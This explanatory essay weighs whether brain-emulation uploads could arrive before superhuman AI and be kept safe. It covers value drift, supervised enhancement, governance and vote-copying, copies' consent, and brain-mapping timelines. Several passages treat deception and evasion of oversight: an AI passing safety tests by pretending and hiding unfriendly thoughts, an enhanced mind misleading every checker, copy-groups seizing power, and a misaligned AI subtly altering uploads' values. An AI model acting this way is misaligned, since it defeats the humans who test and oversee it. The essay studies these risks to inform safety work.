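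This is a good reply, but it depends on the upload learning to prevent drift faster than it drifts. Gandhi could refuse an offer to make him evil because he would have known what it was, but an upload still working by trial and error doesn't know what each change will do. Once it learns to preserve its values, it will preserve the ones it has by then, so the missing 10 percent is probably lost permanently.

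A project can supervise an upload's enhancement instead of leaving it all to the upload. Yudkowsky proposes "controlled ascent" for AI, in which the AI stops improving itself when it is changing too fast for humans to supervise. In his example, an AI that has made 50,000 improvements without anyone checking stops and calls its programmers, and if it somehow reaches 51,000, it shuts itself down. A project could hold an upload to a much stricter limit, perhaps a single change between checks. It could also keep an unmodified copy of the upload and ask whether that copy approves of the modified version.

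The unmodified copy would be a good judge of the first few successors, because it could still understand them. With later ones, it would be like a child judging an adult. If a much cleverer successor explained why it no longer cared about something, the copy might not be able to tell wisdom from an excuse. Yudkowsky also warns that once an AI is mature enough to notice the restrictions on it, they work only if it agrees with the reasons for them, and the same would be true of an enhanced upload.

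Some people would say that not all of this change is loss. Few adults want back the values they had at fourteen, and most people are glad that their society no longer has the values of 1700. On this view, raising people's intelligence and seeing what they come to care about is the most direct way to find out what they would want if they knew more and had thought longer, and it doesn't require a theorist to guess.

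A lot depends on what causes a change in values. Someone who gives up meat after learning how farmers treat animals has a reason that her younger self might have accepted. If her compassion instead faded because a stronger connection in one brain region weakened another, the change would only be an accident. The two changes might feel the same to her, since she would approve of her new values either way. Enhancement would be much safer if engineers could reliably tell them apart, but that would take much of the understanding of values that they lack.

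A population's values can also drift even if no individual's values change. Bostrom calls the gradual and irreversible disappearance of what people value a "whimper", and he thinks evolution could cause one. Suppose 99 percent of uploads are careful and double their numbers every year. The other 1 percent strip out whatever slows them down, such as friendship or leisure, and double every six months. With enough hardware for all of them, the stripped-down uploads would make up about 91 percent of the population after ten years. Somebody would have to restrain them to prevent this, and Bostrom suspects this kind of process may be impossible to stop once it has begun.

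### Who volunteers first

The first people to be uploaded and enhanced would be volunteers, who may not be typical. Early destructive scans would probably be very risky, so they might attract people who take risks lightly. Enhancement by trial and error would then appeal most to uploads that didn't mind making many damaged copies of themselves and deleting them.

Two mild filters like these can have a large combined effect. Suppose 1 percent of people are reckless, and half of them would volunteer for an early scan, but only 1 percent of everyone else would. About a third of the volunteers would then be reckless. If 80 percent of the reckless uploads were willing to experiment on damaged copies, but only 10 percent of the others were, about 80 percent of the uploads that began enhancing themselves would be reckless. These figures are made up, but the method of enhancement could do as much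 as the scan to select reckless people.

However, people can accept risks to themselves without being careless with others. Test pilots do dangerous work and tend to be meticulous about it. Elke Weber and colleagues found in 2002 that people who take risks in one area, such as sport, often don't in another, such as money. Later research also found a general tendency to take risks, so willingness to risk a scan may still be a weak warning sign.

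There are also sensible reasons to volunteer. A cautious person who is about to die loses little by trying a risky scan. A project could start with people who had arranged for their brains to be preserved after death, so that no healthy person had to take the risk, though these people are an unusual group too. Many people who worry about AI safety also like the idea of uploading, so some volunteers would be the kind of people a careful project wanted, though most enthusiasts for uploading may not share that worry.

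The simplest remedy is for the project to choose among its volunteers and to enhance no one until scans are reliable enough to attract ordinary people. A project with no competitors could do this, but one in a race might take whoever was willing, and then the most reckless project would probably be the first to enhance its uploads.

The worry about damaged copies is harder to answer. Someone willing to create a thousand broken minds to get one improved mind is willing to harm others. A person as compassionate as the project wanted might refuse to take part, and the project would have to carry on with someone else. Alternatively, parents could select embryos with genes linked to higher intelligence, and the project could scan some of the resulting adults if they agree. This would produce far fewer damaged minds because the genes still have to build a working person. But the gains would be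 smaller, and the project would have to wait about twenty years for the children to grow up.

### Comparing an upload with a designed AI

Yudkowsky considers whether it would be safer for uploaded humans to become the first superintelligence. He answers that in an ideal world, a friendly AI would be so obviously more trustworthy than any person or community that people would choose it even if they already had a working uploading machine.

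He has two main reasons. The first is that the tendency to abuse power is a complicated product of evolution, and he thinks such adaptations are no more likely to appear by themselves in a program than a pizza is to grow on a palm tree. The second is that engineers could test an AI more harshly than any human could bear. In what he calls a "wisdom tournament", they would shut down half of the AI's mind, feed it false information, add bugs and biases, and switch off its safeguards. If it still made the right decisions under tests that "would have broken Gandhi", they could trust it. He allows that people might have to release an AI that fell short of this standard if waiting seriously risked something worse, such as a war fought with new weapons.

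Yudkowsky (2008) adds an engineering argument in his chapter *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*. He compares enhancing a human to enlarging a living bird in stages, without killing it, until it is the size of a Boeing 747 and flies as fast. Building the aeroplane would be easier, and anyone who knew how to enlarge the bird would already understand flight, so starting with a bird doesn't avoid the difficult theory.

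The analogy is less convincing for modest improvements than for turning a person into a superintelligence. Evolution made larger birds from smaller ones without any theory of flight, and a project could improve a brain somewhat in the same way. But the project would also have to preserve the upload's character, a constraint evolution did not face with birds. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he had no strong confidence that friendly AI was either easier or safer than augmenting humans.

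Yudkowsky (2006) opens a draft chapter by warning that the greatest danger of AI is that people conclude too early that they understand it. An enhanced upload could make that mistake even more tempting, because it might tell the same jokes as the original person and remember everyone's birthday long after its aims had changed.

The 2001 comparison is flawed because it sets an ideal AI against a real human. Nobody has shown that they can build an AI that would deserve to pass a wisdom tournament. The point about pizza and palm trees made more sense when Yudkowsky expected programmers to design a mind's goals deliberately. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people lying and seizing power, so engineers can't assume that an AI trained on it would be free of those habits. An AI might also pass the tests by pretending, and Yudkowsky advised designers to assume that an AI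 could hide unfriendly thoughts if it tried.

He seems to have become more favourable to enhancing humans since then. Faggella interviewed him in *Human Augmentation as a Safer AGI Pathway*. But augmentation can mean making people somewhat cleverer so that they can work out how to build a safe AI. Someone could support that and still refuse to let any upload enhance itself to the point where nobody could stop it.

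## Who would be enhanced, and under whose authority

An upload could keep its good character through every enhancement and still use its power over people who never agreed to give it that power. Unlike a president, who answers to voters, a mind that nobody can overrule answers to others only if it chooses to. Anyone who plans to enhance uploads therefore has to settle, while the uploads can still be stopped, who will be enhanced first and who may stop them.

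### Why human values are not enough

In *3. Uploading*, a LessWrong post, Roger Dearnaley argues that an upload with human values would not necessarily be aligned with humanity, in the sense of wanting what is good for everyone, though many enthusiasts assume it would. Having human desires is different from wanting other people to get what they desire, which he writes is unusual enough that we have a special word for it, love. Stalin had human desires, and nobody would have needed to invent locks if people were aligned with one another. An aligned agent would have no selfish wishes and would want to stay alive only to go on helping. Dearnaley doubts that even extremely good parents come close to this, so a faithful copy of a person wouldn't either.

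For the same reason, uploads would not be aligned with each other. He argues that someone who uploads early and reaches an IQ of 1,000 is still helpless against someone with Stalin's morals who has reached 10,000. His remedy is a legal system run by an aligned AI at least twice as clever as the cleverest upload. In his view only aligned AI can make uploading safe, which reverses the hope that uploads would help people build safe AI.

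Dearnaley sets a very high standard by asking that an upload be free of selfish wishes. Nobody expects this of judges, because other people can remove a bad judge, but that safeguard is missing for an upload that nobody can remove. His remedy, an AI to police uploads, would come too late if somebody enhanced an upload before anyone had built that AI. In the comments on *A world of competing human emulations*, one person worries that uploading allows bigger differences in power than ever before. Another expects that people will put a huge amount of thought into a plan once uploading looks practical. The plan would have to specify how many people to enhance and who gives permission.

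### One chosen person

A project could search the world for one person of exceptional character and enhance nobody else. That person would have no enhanced rivals to race against, and testers could spend all their time on a single mind. The project would also be much less likely to include somebody dangerous than if it chose a thousand people. This arrangement is the quickest, which matters if a reckless project is close behind.

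If the wrong person is chosen for enhancement, there is no remedy. Besides the danger of a selfish takeover, Dearnaley thinks even a very moral person could become a "micromanaging prescriptive autocrat". An upload that could see that someone's job and marriage were making them miserable, and could fix both in a second, would need a lot of restraint not to interfere.

The people who chose whom to enhance would also have enormous influence. A committee would probably pick someone whose judgement it admired, often someone who agreed with it, and billions of people could end up living by the opinions of a committee they had never heard of. A lottery would prevent this favouritism but give up the careful selection that made the arrangement attractive.

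### A varied group enhanced in step

A project could enhance a dozen people with different backgrounds and beliefs, and let none of them begin a new stage of enhancement until all of them had finished the previous one. Each would then live among equals who could notice if something was wrong.

Suppose each of the group's twelve members has a 30 percent chance of spotting a dangerous flaw in the next enhancement. If they spot flaws independently, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.7¹², or about 99 percent. But twelve copies of the same person might all spot or miss the same flaws, and then the chance would stay at 30 percent.

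To make use of this, the group must let any member veto a stage. But if each member has a 5 percent chance of objecting to a safe stage by mistake, the group will block about 46 percent of safe stages. A project with no competitors may find that delay acceptable, but a project in a race would be tempted to replace the veto with a majority vote.

Keeping the members at the same level of ability would also be hard. Shulman expects some improvements to depend on the quirks of the person they were tested on, so a change that helps a physicist might do nothing for a nurse. The group would have to wait for its slowest member or let the physicist advance first, and whoever is ahead will probably be best at finding the next improvement.

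The members might also stay equal and friendly with each other but treat everyone else badly. Twelve uploads who think a thousand times faster than other people could come to feel they have more in common with each other than with anyone outside the group. Their equality protects outsiders only if at least one of them takes the outsiders' side.

### A public body that licenses each stage

A legislature could forbid anyone to enhance an upload without a licence, and create an agency to decide on each stage of enhancement separately. The agency would test the upload, publish the results and hear objections before letting the project continue. This would give people who will never be uploads a formal say.

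The agency would need to know what was running on private computers. Bostrom and Shulman's tentative list of principles, *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023), says that society must be able to govern any hardware that could house a digital mind. It suggests sending in a digital inspector that can see everything on a machine, reports only whether it has found a crime, and then discards its memories. If the inspector's source code is public, the owner can check that it does nothing else. The paper acknowledges that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

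An agency's 30-day review would feel like 82 years to an upload running at a thousand times human speed. The agency could pause the upload while it deliberated, but it couldn't pause a rival in another country. The agency would also have no authority over the people in that country, though they would have to live with the results of its decision.

The agency's largest problem is that it could judge only the early stages. Later, its experts would depend on the upload's own explanations, and so would the courts, legislators and journalists who are supposed to catch the agency's mistakes. They can normally check one another because each can find things out independently, but a mind clever enough to mislead one of them could probably mislead them all. Before the first stage begins, the agency should therefore decide which stage will be the last it approves. It could also insist on enhancing a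 varied group, whose members could check one another as equals while the public can still refuse.

### When one voter becomes a million

A public body gets its authority from voters, and uploads can easily create more voters by copying themselves. Suppose ten million people are evenly split over whether to license the next stage. An upload who supports it makes a million copies of herself the night before the referendum and deletes them the day after. Her side wins six million to five million. Bostrom and Shulman conclude that once anyone can mass-produce minds that reliably support a cause, a democracy must either regulate their creation or modify the rule of one person, one vote.

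Dearnaley would give one vote to each original biological person. A million copies of one woman would share one vote, and she would share it too if she survived the scan. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, suggest a similar rule, and they suggest testing its fairness by asking whether we would accept it for biological humans. If people could duplicate themselves at will, countries would surely stop elections from depending on who could afford the most "voting-clones".

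Dearnaley also divides human rights and moral worth among the copies, which goes too far. If a million copies share one unit of moral worth, torturing one is only a millionth as bad as torturing someone who has never been copied, although the copy suffers just as much. Shulman and Bostrom propose that two beings with the same abilities and conscious experience have the same moral status, however they came to exist. A country can accept this and still limit copies' votes, just as it protects children without letting them vote.

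Shared votes would become less fair over time. Two copies who separated forty years ago might have different families and opposite politics but still have half a vote each. In *Ideas wanted*, a LessWrong discussion about democracy among uploads, someone suggested giving copies full votes once they have had time to diverge, and another participant compared this to making children wait 18 years. But an upload running at a thousand times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week, and people could choose to copy minds that rarely change their opinions. Someone else asked whether an upload running at ten times human speed should get ten votes, since it would experience a four-year government as lasting 40 years. Someone replied that this would give more power to the rich if money buys speed.

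A more unusual proposal in the same discussion was to build a representative from memories that citizens contribute, discarding duplicates so that a million copies of one person would add almost nothing. The representative might know what it was like to be poor or to lose a child, but whoever merged the memories would have great influence over what it concluded from them.

*Comment on "Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society"* objects that rules in the spirit of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights are too anthropomorphic for future digital minds. Such rules would suit uploads better than other digital minds, at least until somebody copies or edits the uploads. A voting rule also can't limit influence, because an upload able to persuade a million people could sway a vote without copying itself.

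### Groups made of one person's copies

In "Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms" (2010), Shulman gives several reasons why an upload might accept deletion for the sake of its group of copies, which he calls a "superorganism". Someone who thinks survival is a matter of psychological continuity may not mind being deleted if a nearly identical copy carries on. Others may regard deletion as death and accept it anyway. A soldier who would die once for her country might do it a hundred million times, as long as some copy took up her plans. Even a selfish person who expects to become two copies, and cares equally about both, will want them to be loyal to each other.

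This loyalty would make a group of copies very strong. Shulman imagines two powers that could each destroy the other by striking first, though retaliation would kill 90 percent of the attacker's population. Ordinary people would not accept a 90 percent chance of death. A group of copies might attack anyway, because it could replace its losses on the hardware it captured.

Such a group would also be hard to restrain from within. Tyrants depend on people who may change their minds. In August 1991, an elite Soviet unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev soon collapsed. A government that regularly restored its copies from a saved state would not have this problem, because an officer horrified by his orders would be restored with no memory of them. Shulman thinks it could staff its entire police force and army this way, with one copy for every resident.

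Hanson, in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubts that coordination through shared values would spread very far. He observes that teams share values more closely than nations do, and that loyalty seems to get harder to maintain as groups grow. Copies that adapted to different jobs might also be impossible to merge again, and a group that kept resetting everyone to one version would lose what its members had learned. He thinks property rights, contracts and trade could provide most of the same coordination without shared values.

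Hanson gives good reasons to doubt that one superorganism would run the whole economy, but a much smaller group could dominate an enhancement project. A few thousand copies could be enough, and they might share values because they all came from one intensely trained upload, a reason Hanson accepts. An agency that wants a project's members to check each other should therefore count the original people, regardless of how many copies each has.

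### Bostrom's case for a singleton

Shulman expects superorganisms to make a singleton easier to form, and Bostrom had already argued that the world might need one. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), he returns to his worry that uploads without friendship or leisure would outbreed the rest. Some uploads might replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the job more efficiently, until perhaps nobody conscious is left. To prevent this, somebody has to change which ways of life succeed, for example by taxing the uploads that only work and multiply and subsidising the rest.

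In the earlier example, stripped-down uploads took over within ten years because they doubled their numbers twice as often as careful ones. A tax that took half of what they spent on copying themselves would remove that advantage. But if one country with 1 percent of the world's uploads refused to impose the tax, its uploads would take over just as quickly. The tax works only if no country can opt out, which is why Bostrom thinks a singleton might be necessary.

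Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, says that a singleton could prevent arms races and a wasteful rush to colonise space. It could be a dictatorship, but it could also be a democratic world republic or a moral code that everybody enforced on everybody else. A "transcending upload", his term for an uploaded mind that becomes superintelligent, would also count if it achieved world domination.

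Bostrom himself raises the main objection, that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilisation goes bad. When one country is badly run today, its people can leave, its neighbours can intervene, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would be possible if a singleton governed everywhere. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that digital error correction could preserve an institution's values for millions or even billions of years. If the institution stored copies of them in many places, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate act could wipe them out.

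A singleton could hold elections, or let regions live under different laws so that people could compare them. These measures would make errors correctable only if voters could overrule whoever was in charge, and they couldn't overrule a superhuman upload that refused to leave. A world of rivals isn't safe either, because competition pushes all of them in the same direction. Bostrom's argument gives good support to common rules on copying and enhancement, but much weaker support to making one enhanced mind the ruler.

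### What a person can agree to for their copies

Enhancement by trial and error would damage many copies, whoever went first. Hanson thinks uploads could agree to the terms of a copy's life before creating it, including that it will end when the copy can no longer pay for hardware. Ulysses similarly committed himself in advance when he told his crew to tie him to the mast and ignore him when the Sirens' song made him beg for release.

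A volunteer's advance agreement to let a project delete her copies shouldn't bind a copy that objects. If the copy is a new person, the volunteer can't consent on its behalf any more than a mother can sign away her daughter's life. If the copy is the volunteer herself, she can normally withdraw her consent to being harmed, just as courts won't enforce a contract to become a slave. Ulysses's crew ignored his pleas to be untied, as he had ordered, but they did it for his own safety and released him afterwards. A project that deletes a protesting copy does it for somebody else's benefit.

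The project should ask each copy separately before changing it. If it made 1,000 copies in each of fifty rounds and one in ten refused, it would have to provide for the 5,000 that refused. A damaged copy might no longer understand the question, so the project should treat its fear or distress as a reason to stop.

Even a copy's free agreement might not mean much after many rounds of experiments. Bostrom and Shulman warn that consent is an unreliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it, or when an unusually compliant person makes an enormous number of copies for others to exploit. Trial and error could engineer consent by accident, because a project that continued only with copies that said yes would select for compliance as well as intelligence, and eventually no copy would refuse anything. An outside advocate could ask what the original volunteer would have said about each new experiment.

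Deleting a failed copy might also seriously wrong it. Shulman and Bostrom point out that a digital mind could be psychologically mature and lose nearly all of a very long potential life. They also suggest keeping saved states of early AIs that people restrict for public safety, so that the AIs can be compensated later. A project could store its damaged copies for the same reason, and restart them if it learned how to repair them.

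### Restoring an earlier version

Restoring an upload from a backup is the simplest way to undo a bad enhancement, but it ends the version that is running now. Shulman mentions the view that this is no worse than forgetting a night of carousing. That comparison works for the loss of one evening, but an upload restored from a ten-year-old backup would lose every friendship it had made since, and the restored version wouldn't know what it had lost. The harm grows with the length of the gap if psychological connections are what matter, but if each running version is a separate person, restoring even a recent backup kills someone.

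The gap between backups should be measured in time as the upload experiences it. At a thousand times human speed, restoring a day-old backup would erase about 2.7 years of the upload's experience. To limit the loss to a week, the project would have to save the upload every ten minutes.

An enhanced upload might sincerely prefer its new values and refuse to be restored to its earlier version. If its refusal were final, nobody could reverse an enhancement that had gone wrong. Overriding this refusal is easier to justify than overriding a copy's refusal to be an experimental subject, because restoration would protect other people, as quarantine does. The agency could make restoration a condition of the licence, which the upload would accept before the first change. It should keep each stage short, and store the later version instead of erasing it so that a mistaken restoration could also be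 reversed.

### An upload that wants to upload everyone

Suppose a project has followed all these rules and enhanced the upload of a kind, careful woman. She thinks about personal identity for what feels to her like a century and concludes that everyone on Earth should be uploaded.

An enhanced upload who thinks everyone should be uploaded could be right and still have no authority to upload them. The philosopher David Estlund calls the step from knowing best to being in charge the "expert/boss fallacy". Her expertise is also open to doubt. Unless somebody was scanned by force, every upload comes from a person who agreed to it, so her confidence that uploading is survival may be inherited from the volunteer. A group of uploads varied in age, religion and politics would have the same blind spot, because none of them would come from a person who had refused. The group would therefore need biological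 members with the power to block its decisions, including some who intend to stay biological.

Her licence to become more intelligent doesn't authorise her to scan other people either. A referendum couldn't give her authority over those who voted no. A legislature could let her publish her reasons, build scanners and offer uploading to anyone who wanted it. Because she might be able to talk people into almost anything, the legislature could restrict her to short public messages and pay for independent advisers. Each person who accepted would then give her permission to scan only their own brain.

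An emergency would give the upload only the authority that any other rescuer has. A threshold deontologist might let her override refusals if enough lives depended on it, but she might be the only one able to tell whether they did, and others would have to judge her afterwards. Georgette Malette, who was given blood she had refused, could sue her doctor in a court he didn't control. But if the upload had scanned everyone on Earth, the judge would be running on the upload's computers, and she could edit his memory of the case.

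## Whether uploads could come before superhuman AI

An upload would start with human values, which might make it safer than an AI built from scratch, but this would help only if uploads came before superhuman AI. Neuroscientists have mapped the nervous system of a fruit fly and simulated parts of its behaviour, but nobody has yet faithfully emulated even a worm.

### What researchers have mapped and simulated

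The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) compares progress across five species in mapping the brain's wiring, recording its activity and simulating it.

| Species | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded | Simulated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 300 | Whole nervous system, about ten times | About half the neurons | Crawling |
| Young zebrafish | 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, tracing unfinished | About 80% of the brain | Following a moving background |
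| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Whole brain and nerve cord | Tens of thousands of neurons | Feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | 70 million | 1 mm³, with about 120,000 neurons | About a million neurons | Parts of the brain |
| Human | 86 billion | 1 mm³, mostly unchecked | Tiny areas, in patients | A crude model of the whole brain |

The newest maps are of flies. *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025) describes the first finished map of a male fly's brain and nerve cord, which together have 166,691 neurons. Seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image them. Software then traced the neurons, and people spent about 44 person-years, or roughly half an hour per neuron, correcting its mistakes. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome* (Bates, Phelps and colleagues, 2026) describes a map of a female made in the same way, with 155,916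 neurons checked at least roughly.

Even these fly maps are incomplete at the finest scale. Researchers have identified the neurons on both sides of about 40 percent of the synapses in the male and 18 percent in the female. These gaps may matter little for studying flies in general, because the female map agrees well with earlier ones about which types of neuron connect. They would matter more for copying one person's memories, which probably depend on individual synapses.

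Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer*, describes how a group at Berkeley turned an earlier fly map into a working model in 2024. Each simulated neuron has a charge V that changes according to a simple rule:

dV/dt = (V₀ − V)/τ + I

V₀ is the neuron's resting level, τ sets how quickly its charge leaks away, and I is the input from other neurons. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets, which raises or lowers the charge of the neurons it connects to. When the group activated the taste neurons that detect sugar, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in patterns reasonably close to recordings from real flies. But most of the virtual brain was inactive, and the model could not learn.

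In March 2026, the company Eon Systems released a video of this model controlling a virtual body. The fly follows a taste to some food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust builds up, and then eats. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) explains the loop behind it:

1. Events in the virtual world activate chosen sensory neurons, such as those for sugar or dust.
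2. The brain model calculates the response over the next 15 milliseconds.
3. The activity of a few neurons that normally carry signals from the brain to the body sets commands such as "turn" or "groom".
4. Separate programs, trained to imitate real flies, turn these commands into leg movements, which change what the fly senses next.

Eon's model uses only a few of the more than a thousand neurons that carry signals from a real fly's brain to its body, and Eon's engineers chose by hand how strongly those few affect the simulated fly's movements. The model's visual system has little effect on what the simulated fly does.

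The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported Eon's claim to have emulated a fly's entire brain. Two weeks after the announcement, Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington released a paper in which they connected a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body and trained the combination to walk. A worm has no legs, so the walking must come from the training and the body. The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* quotes researchers who suspect that a randomly wired network might learn to walk too. Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, agreed that his company's fly is "not a full blown copy". The better evidence for the fly brain model is its earlier match with recordings from real flies.

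The same problem could arise with people. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine a language model trained on someone's diary. It might write just like that person, but if asked about a childhood event the diary never mentioned, it would probably invent an answer. A real emulation would either have the memory or know that it didn't.

Models of larger brains rely more on guesswork. In 2025, American and Japanese researchers simulated a mouse cortex with nearly ten million neurons and 26 billion synapses, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*. They used databases of cell types and connections because nobody has mapped a whole mouse cortex at the level of synapses. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, as many as a human brain has. They estimated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about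 600 synapses, a tenth to a fifth of the real number. Even with 14,000 graphics processors, the model ran at 1/120 of normal speed.

### Why a wiring map is not enough

Researchers published a neural wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. Forty years later, the best simulation of the worm can move but not learn, and it doesn't copy any particular worm.

A map of the brain's wiring shows which neurons connect but not exactly how they affect each other. Suppose neuron A connects to neuron B through ten synapses, and B fires when its input reaches 8 units. A signal from A makes B fire if each synapse contributes 1 unit, but not if each contributes half a unit. The two cases could look the same under an electron microscope, which shows the shape of a synapse but not most of the molecules that determine its strength. Scientists have already found mismatches in flies and worms between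 the wiring and the way signals travel (The Transmitter, *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals*).

To find the missing numbers, researchers record living neurons and adjust the model until it behaves like them. The best optical methods can record about a million mouse neurons 20 times a second. Schons estimates that a proper whole-brain recording would measure every neuron 200 times a second. For a mouse, that is 700 times as much data as these methods can collect, and for a human, 860,000 times as much. Light also can't reach most of a large brain without surgery. Zanichelli and colleagues therefore suggest recording and mapping the same small animals, learning to predict how neurons behave from their structure and molecules, and applying those predictions to larger brains.

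Learning is even harder to model. A brain changes its synapses over minutes, days and years, so an emulation needs rules for those changes as well as a snapshot of the brain. The rules are hard to observe at work because scientists can image the synapses throughout a brain only once, since doing so destroys it. Most current models leave learning out. The report's website, *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, lists requirements for a "minimal brain emulation" that a model could meet without being able to form new memories.

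An upload with slightly wrong learning rules might seem normal at first. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* compares the likely result to the effects of taking drugs for years: the person would be recognisable, but their personality and emotional reactions would be different. Testers who only compared the upload on its first day with the original person would miss this, so they would have to watch it for months before trusting it with anything important.

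### Which is likely to come first

In 2026, Schons estimated that researchers could accurately emulate a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, a mouse in the 2030s for about a billion dollars, and a human by the late 2040s for tens of billions. He calls these estimates optimistic and says human emulation could easily take another 20 to 50 years beyond that.

Much of his optimism comes from AI. Checking one mouse neuron by hand can take 40 hours, and at that rate a mouse brain's 70 million neurons would take about 1.4 million person-years. PATHFINDER, a tracing tool from Google Research, reduces this work about eightyfold. If that held for a whole mouse brain, the total would fall to about 17,500 person-years, which is still far too many, but further improvements could make it manageable. AI does much less to shorten the time needed to prepare tissue or for an animal to learn something.

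Schons also expects researchers to combine data from many brains, so the first human emulation would be a generic human rather than an upload, which copies a particular person. The case for trusting uploads relies on choosing someone whose character is well known, and a generic emulation would have no past behaviour to judge and nobody who had known it for years.

AI has far more money and people behind it than brain emulation does. Fewer than 500 people work directly on emulation, and *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates its funding at a few tens of millions of dollars a year, compared with hundreds of billions for AI. The post cites a forecast that the world's stock of AI chips will grow from the equivalent of 18 million Nvidia H100 processors at the end of 2025 to 40 million at the end of 2026. It predicts human-level AI within 20 years, and probably within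 five to ten. Forecasts for both technologies are uncertain, but unless AI is deliberately delayed, uploads would come first only if AI progress were unusually slow and emulation progress unusually fast.

### Whether brain research would help AI instead

Spending more on emulation might seem the obvious way to bring uploads forward. However, critics worry that this would speed up a dangerous kind of AI even more:

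1. To make an upload, scientists must learn a lot about how brains process information.
2. They will learn much of it years before they can copy a whole person.
3. Engineers can use this partial knowledge to build neuromorphic AI, which is based on the brain but isn't a copy of anyone.
4. So research on uploading may produce superhuman neuromorphic AI before it produces an upload.

If neuroscientists discovered how the brain learns a new word from hearing it once, a company could build that method into an AI without copying anybody's memories or affections. One supporter of friendly AI would have liked uploads to come first, but couldn't see how to develop them without producing neuromorphic AI on the way.

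One reply is to support only research that helps uploading more than it helps AI. The LessWrong writer who proposed long gaps between rounds of enhancement suggested improving brain scanners but not models of neurons. An upload needs both, but a detailed scan might be of little use to an AI company that didn't know how the neurons worked. The writer also thought evolution had fitted the brain's wiring to real neurons, so the wiring might not work well with artificial ones.

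A commenter objected that AI can learn from brain data directly. Language models learn much about the world by learning to predict text, and an AI might learn human ways of thinking by learning to predict brain activity, without anyone first understanding the neurons. The commenter added that people would surely train AI on the expensive scans during the decades before anyone could upload a whole person. The writer admitted not having considered this possibility.

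According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), scientists at Stanford plan to train a model of the human brain on data they will collect over five years, though its usefulness is still in question. Nobody has shown that brain data would make AI much more capable.

Another problem with the plan to support only scanning is that it would hold back what uploading lacks most, knowledge of how neurons behave. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* notes that brain maps are already growing faster than scientists' ability to record activity across them. If knowledge of how neurons behave came last, the first uploads could also multiply with little warning. Eckersley and Sandberg saw a possible advantage in scanning brains before scientists fully understand them, because there would then be more emulations at the start, but they held this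 view only weakly.

Emulation research may have little effect on AI timelines in any case. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by about a day. At that rate, spending about $30 billion, which a human emulation might cost, would bring it forward by about 300 days. The estimate deserves little weight, because it comes from an appendix mostly written by the language model Claude, and because one important discovery about the brain could matter more than years of ordinary research. But language models have become very capable without copying the brain's design, so AI companies need neuroscience much less than critics once expected.

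The objection would be stronger if governments paused ordinary AI to give uploading more time. Neuromorphic AI might then be the quickest route left to superhuman AI, and the laboratories working on uploading would be best placed to build it. The pause would have to cover those laboratories too, but it would be hard to forbid neuromorphic AI without also forbidding the models that uploading needs.

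### How long AI would have to wait

Some people still hope that emulation could make AI safer. Schons started studying emulation mainly to reduce the risks from AI, but he is now less sure it would help because AI is advancing so fast. Yudkowsky seems interested in making people smarter instead, but if parents did this by selecting embryos, AI development would have to be delayed by about twenty years.

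The table shows how many years governments would have to delay human-level AI for a human emulation to arrive at the same time. It uses 2048 for Schons's "late 2040s" and adds the 20 and 50 years by which he thinks the emulation could be delayed.

| Human-level AI without a delay | Emulation in 2048 | Emulation in 2068 | Emulation in 2098 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2031 | 17 years | 37 years | 67 years |
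| 2036 | 12 years | 32 years | 62 years |
| 2046 | 2 years | 22 years | 52 years |

These are minimum delays, because the first emulation would probably be generic and copying a particular person would take longer. In 2023, supporters discussed a plan to produce uploads before 2040. If AI would otherwise arrive between 2031 and 2036, this plan would require delaying it by only four to nine years, but the plan depends on much faster progress than Schons expects.

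A delay of more than a decade would work only if every country and company able to build superhuman AI complied. If chip factories kept running in the meantime, the delay would make a hard takeoff more likely.

Without extra hardware, early uploads might be too few to help much. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that running one upload at human speed would take about 20,000 H100 processors. A project with 1 percent of the AI chips forecast for the end of 2026 could therefore run 20 uploads. Twenty excellent researchers who never retired would be valuable, but hiring twenty people would cost much less.

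A shorter delay might be enough if human-level AI came first and helped finish the work. Researchers would still have to discover the rules by which neurons change, test them by emulating a mouse, and then scan a person. The post's author thinks this would take at least six months even if everything worked the first time, and more realistically over a year. But this estimate assumes help from superintelligent AI, and the uploads were supposed to come before that. With a weaker AI, the work would presumably take longer.

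Relying on AI to build the uploads would also bring back the problem uploads were meant to solve, because people would have to trust the AI before they could trust the uploads. An AI with bad aims could make small changes to an upload's values that no human would notice.
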